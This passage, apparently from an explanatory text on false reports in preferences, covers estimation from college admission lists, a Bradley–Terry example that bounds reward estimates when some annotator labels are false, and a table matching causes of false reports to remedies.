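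In the simulations, estimates that took the lists at face value understated how attractive popular and small colleges were. They also understated how much giving priority to disadvantaged applicants would help those applicants and harm others. Estimates based on the places applicants got were close to the truth, even when a few of the mistakes affected the outcome, but they were less precise because they used less of the information in the lists. This method also needs a large market in which applicants know their scores and costly mistakes are rare.

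Comparisons of texts have no entry scores, but a developer can use an approach that Kleine Buening and colleagues mention and assume a limit on the share of false labels. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators prefer text A to text B, and at most 10 labels are false. The true number for A is then between 50 and 70. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A's advantage in reward is between 0 and 0.85, compared with 0.41 if the labels are taken at face value. This range is valid whether the false labels come from slips, bots or a campaign. More labels from the same crowd won't narrow it to a single value if the share of false ones stays the same. If 11 labels might be false, people might actually prefer B. The approach doesn't help with a mistake that most people make, such as the one about Linda.

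The choice of remedy then depends on which causes an observer can't rule out:

| Cause of the false report | Ask her to confirm it | Explain the rule or give advice | Use a strategy-proof rule | Use an obviously strategy-proof rule | Use an estimator that tolerates false data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A slip | Works if she notices it | Little help | No help | Helps if the choice is also simpler to make | Works if slips are rare |
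| Futile strategising | She confirms it | Often helps, especially plain advice | No help, since honesty already pays | Removes most of it | Works if it rarely affects the outcome |
| A real gain from lying | She confirms it | May teach others to lie | Removes the incentive | Removes the incentive visibly | Works if liars are few |
| Fear of disappointment | She confirms it | Little help | No help | Helps if she can see what is still available | Works if it rarely affects the outcome |
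| No interest in an option that is out of reach | She may not bother to correct it | Little help | No help | Helps if she chooses only from what is available | Works well |
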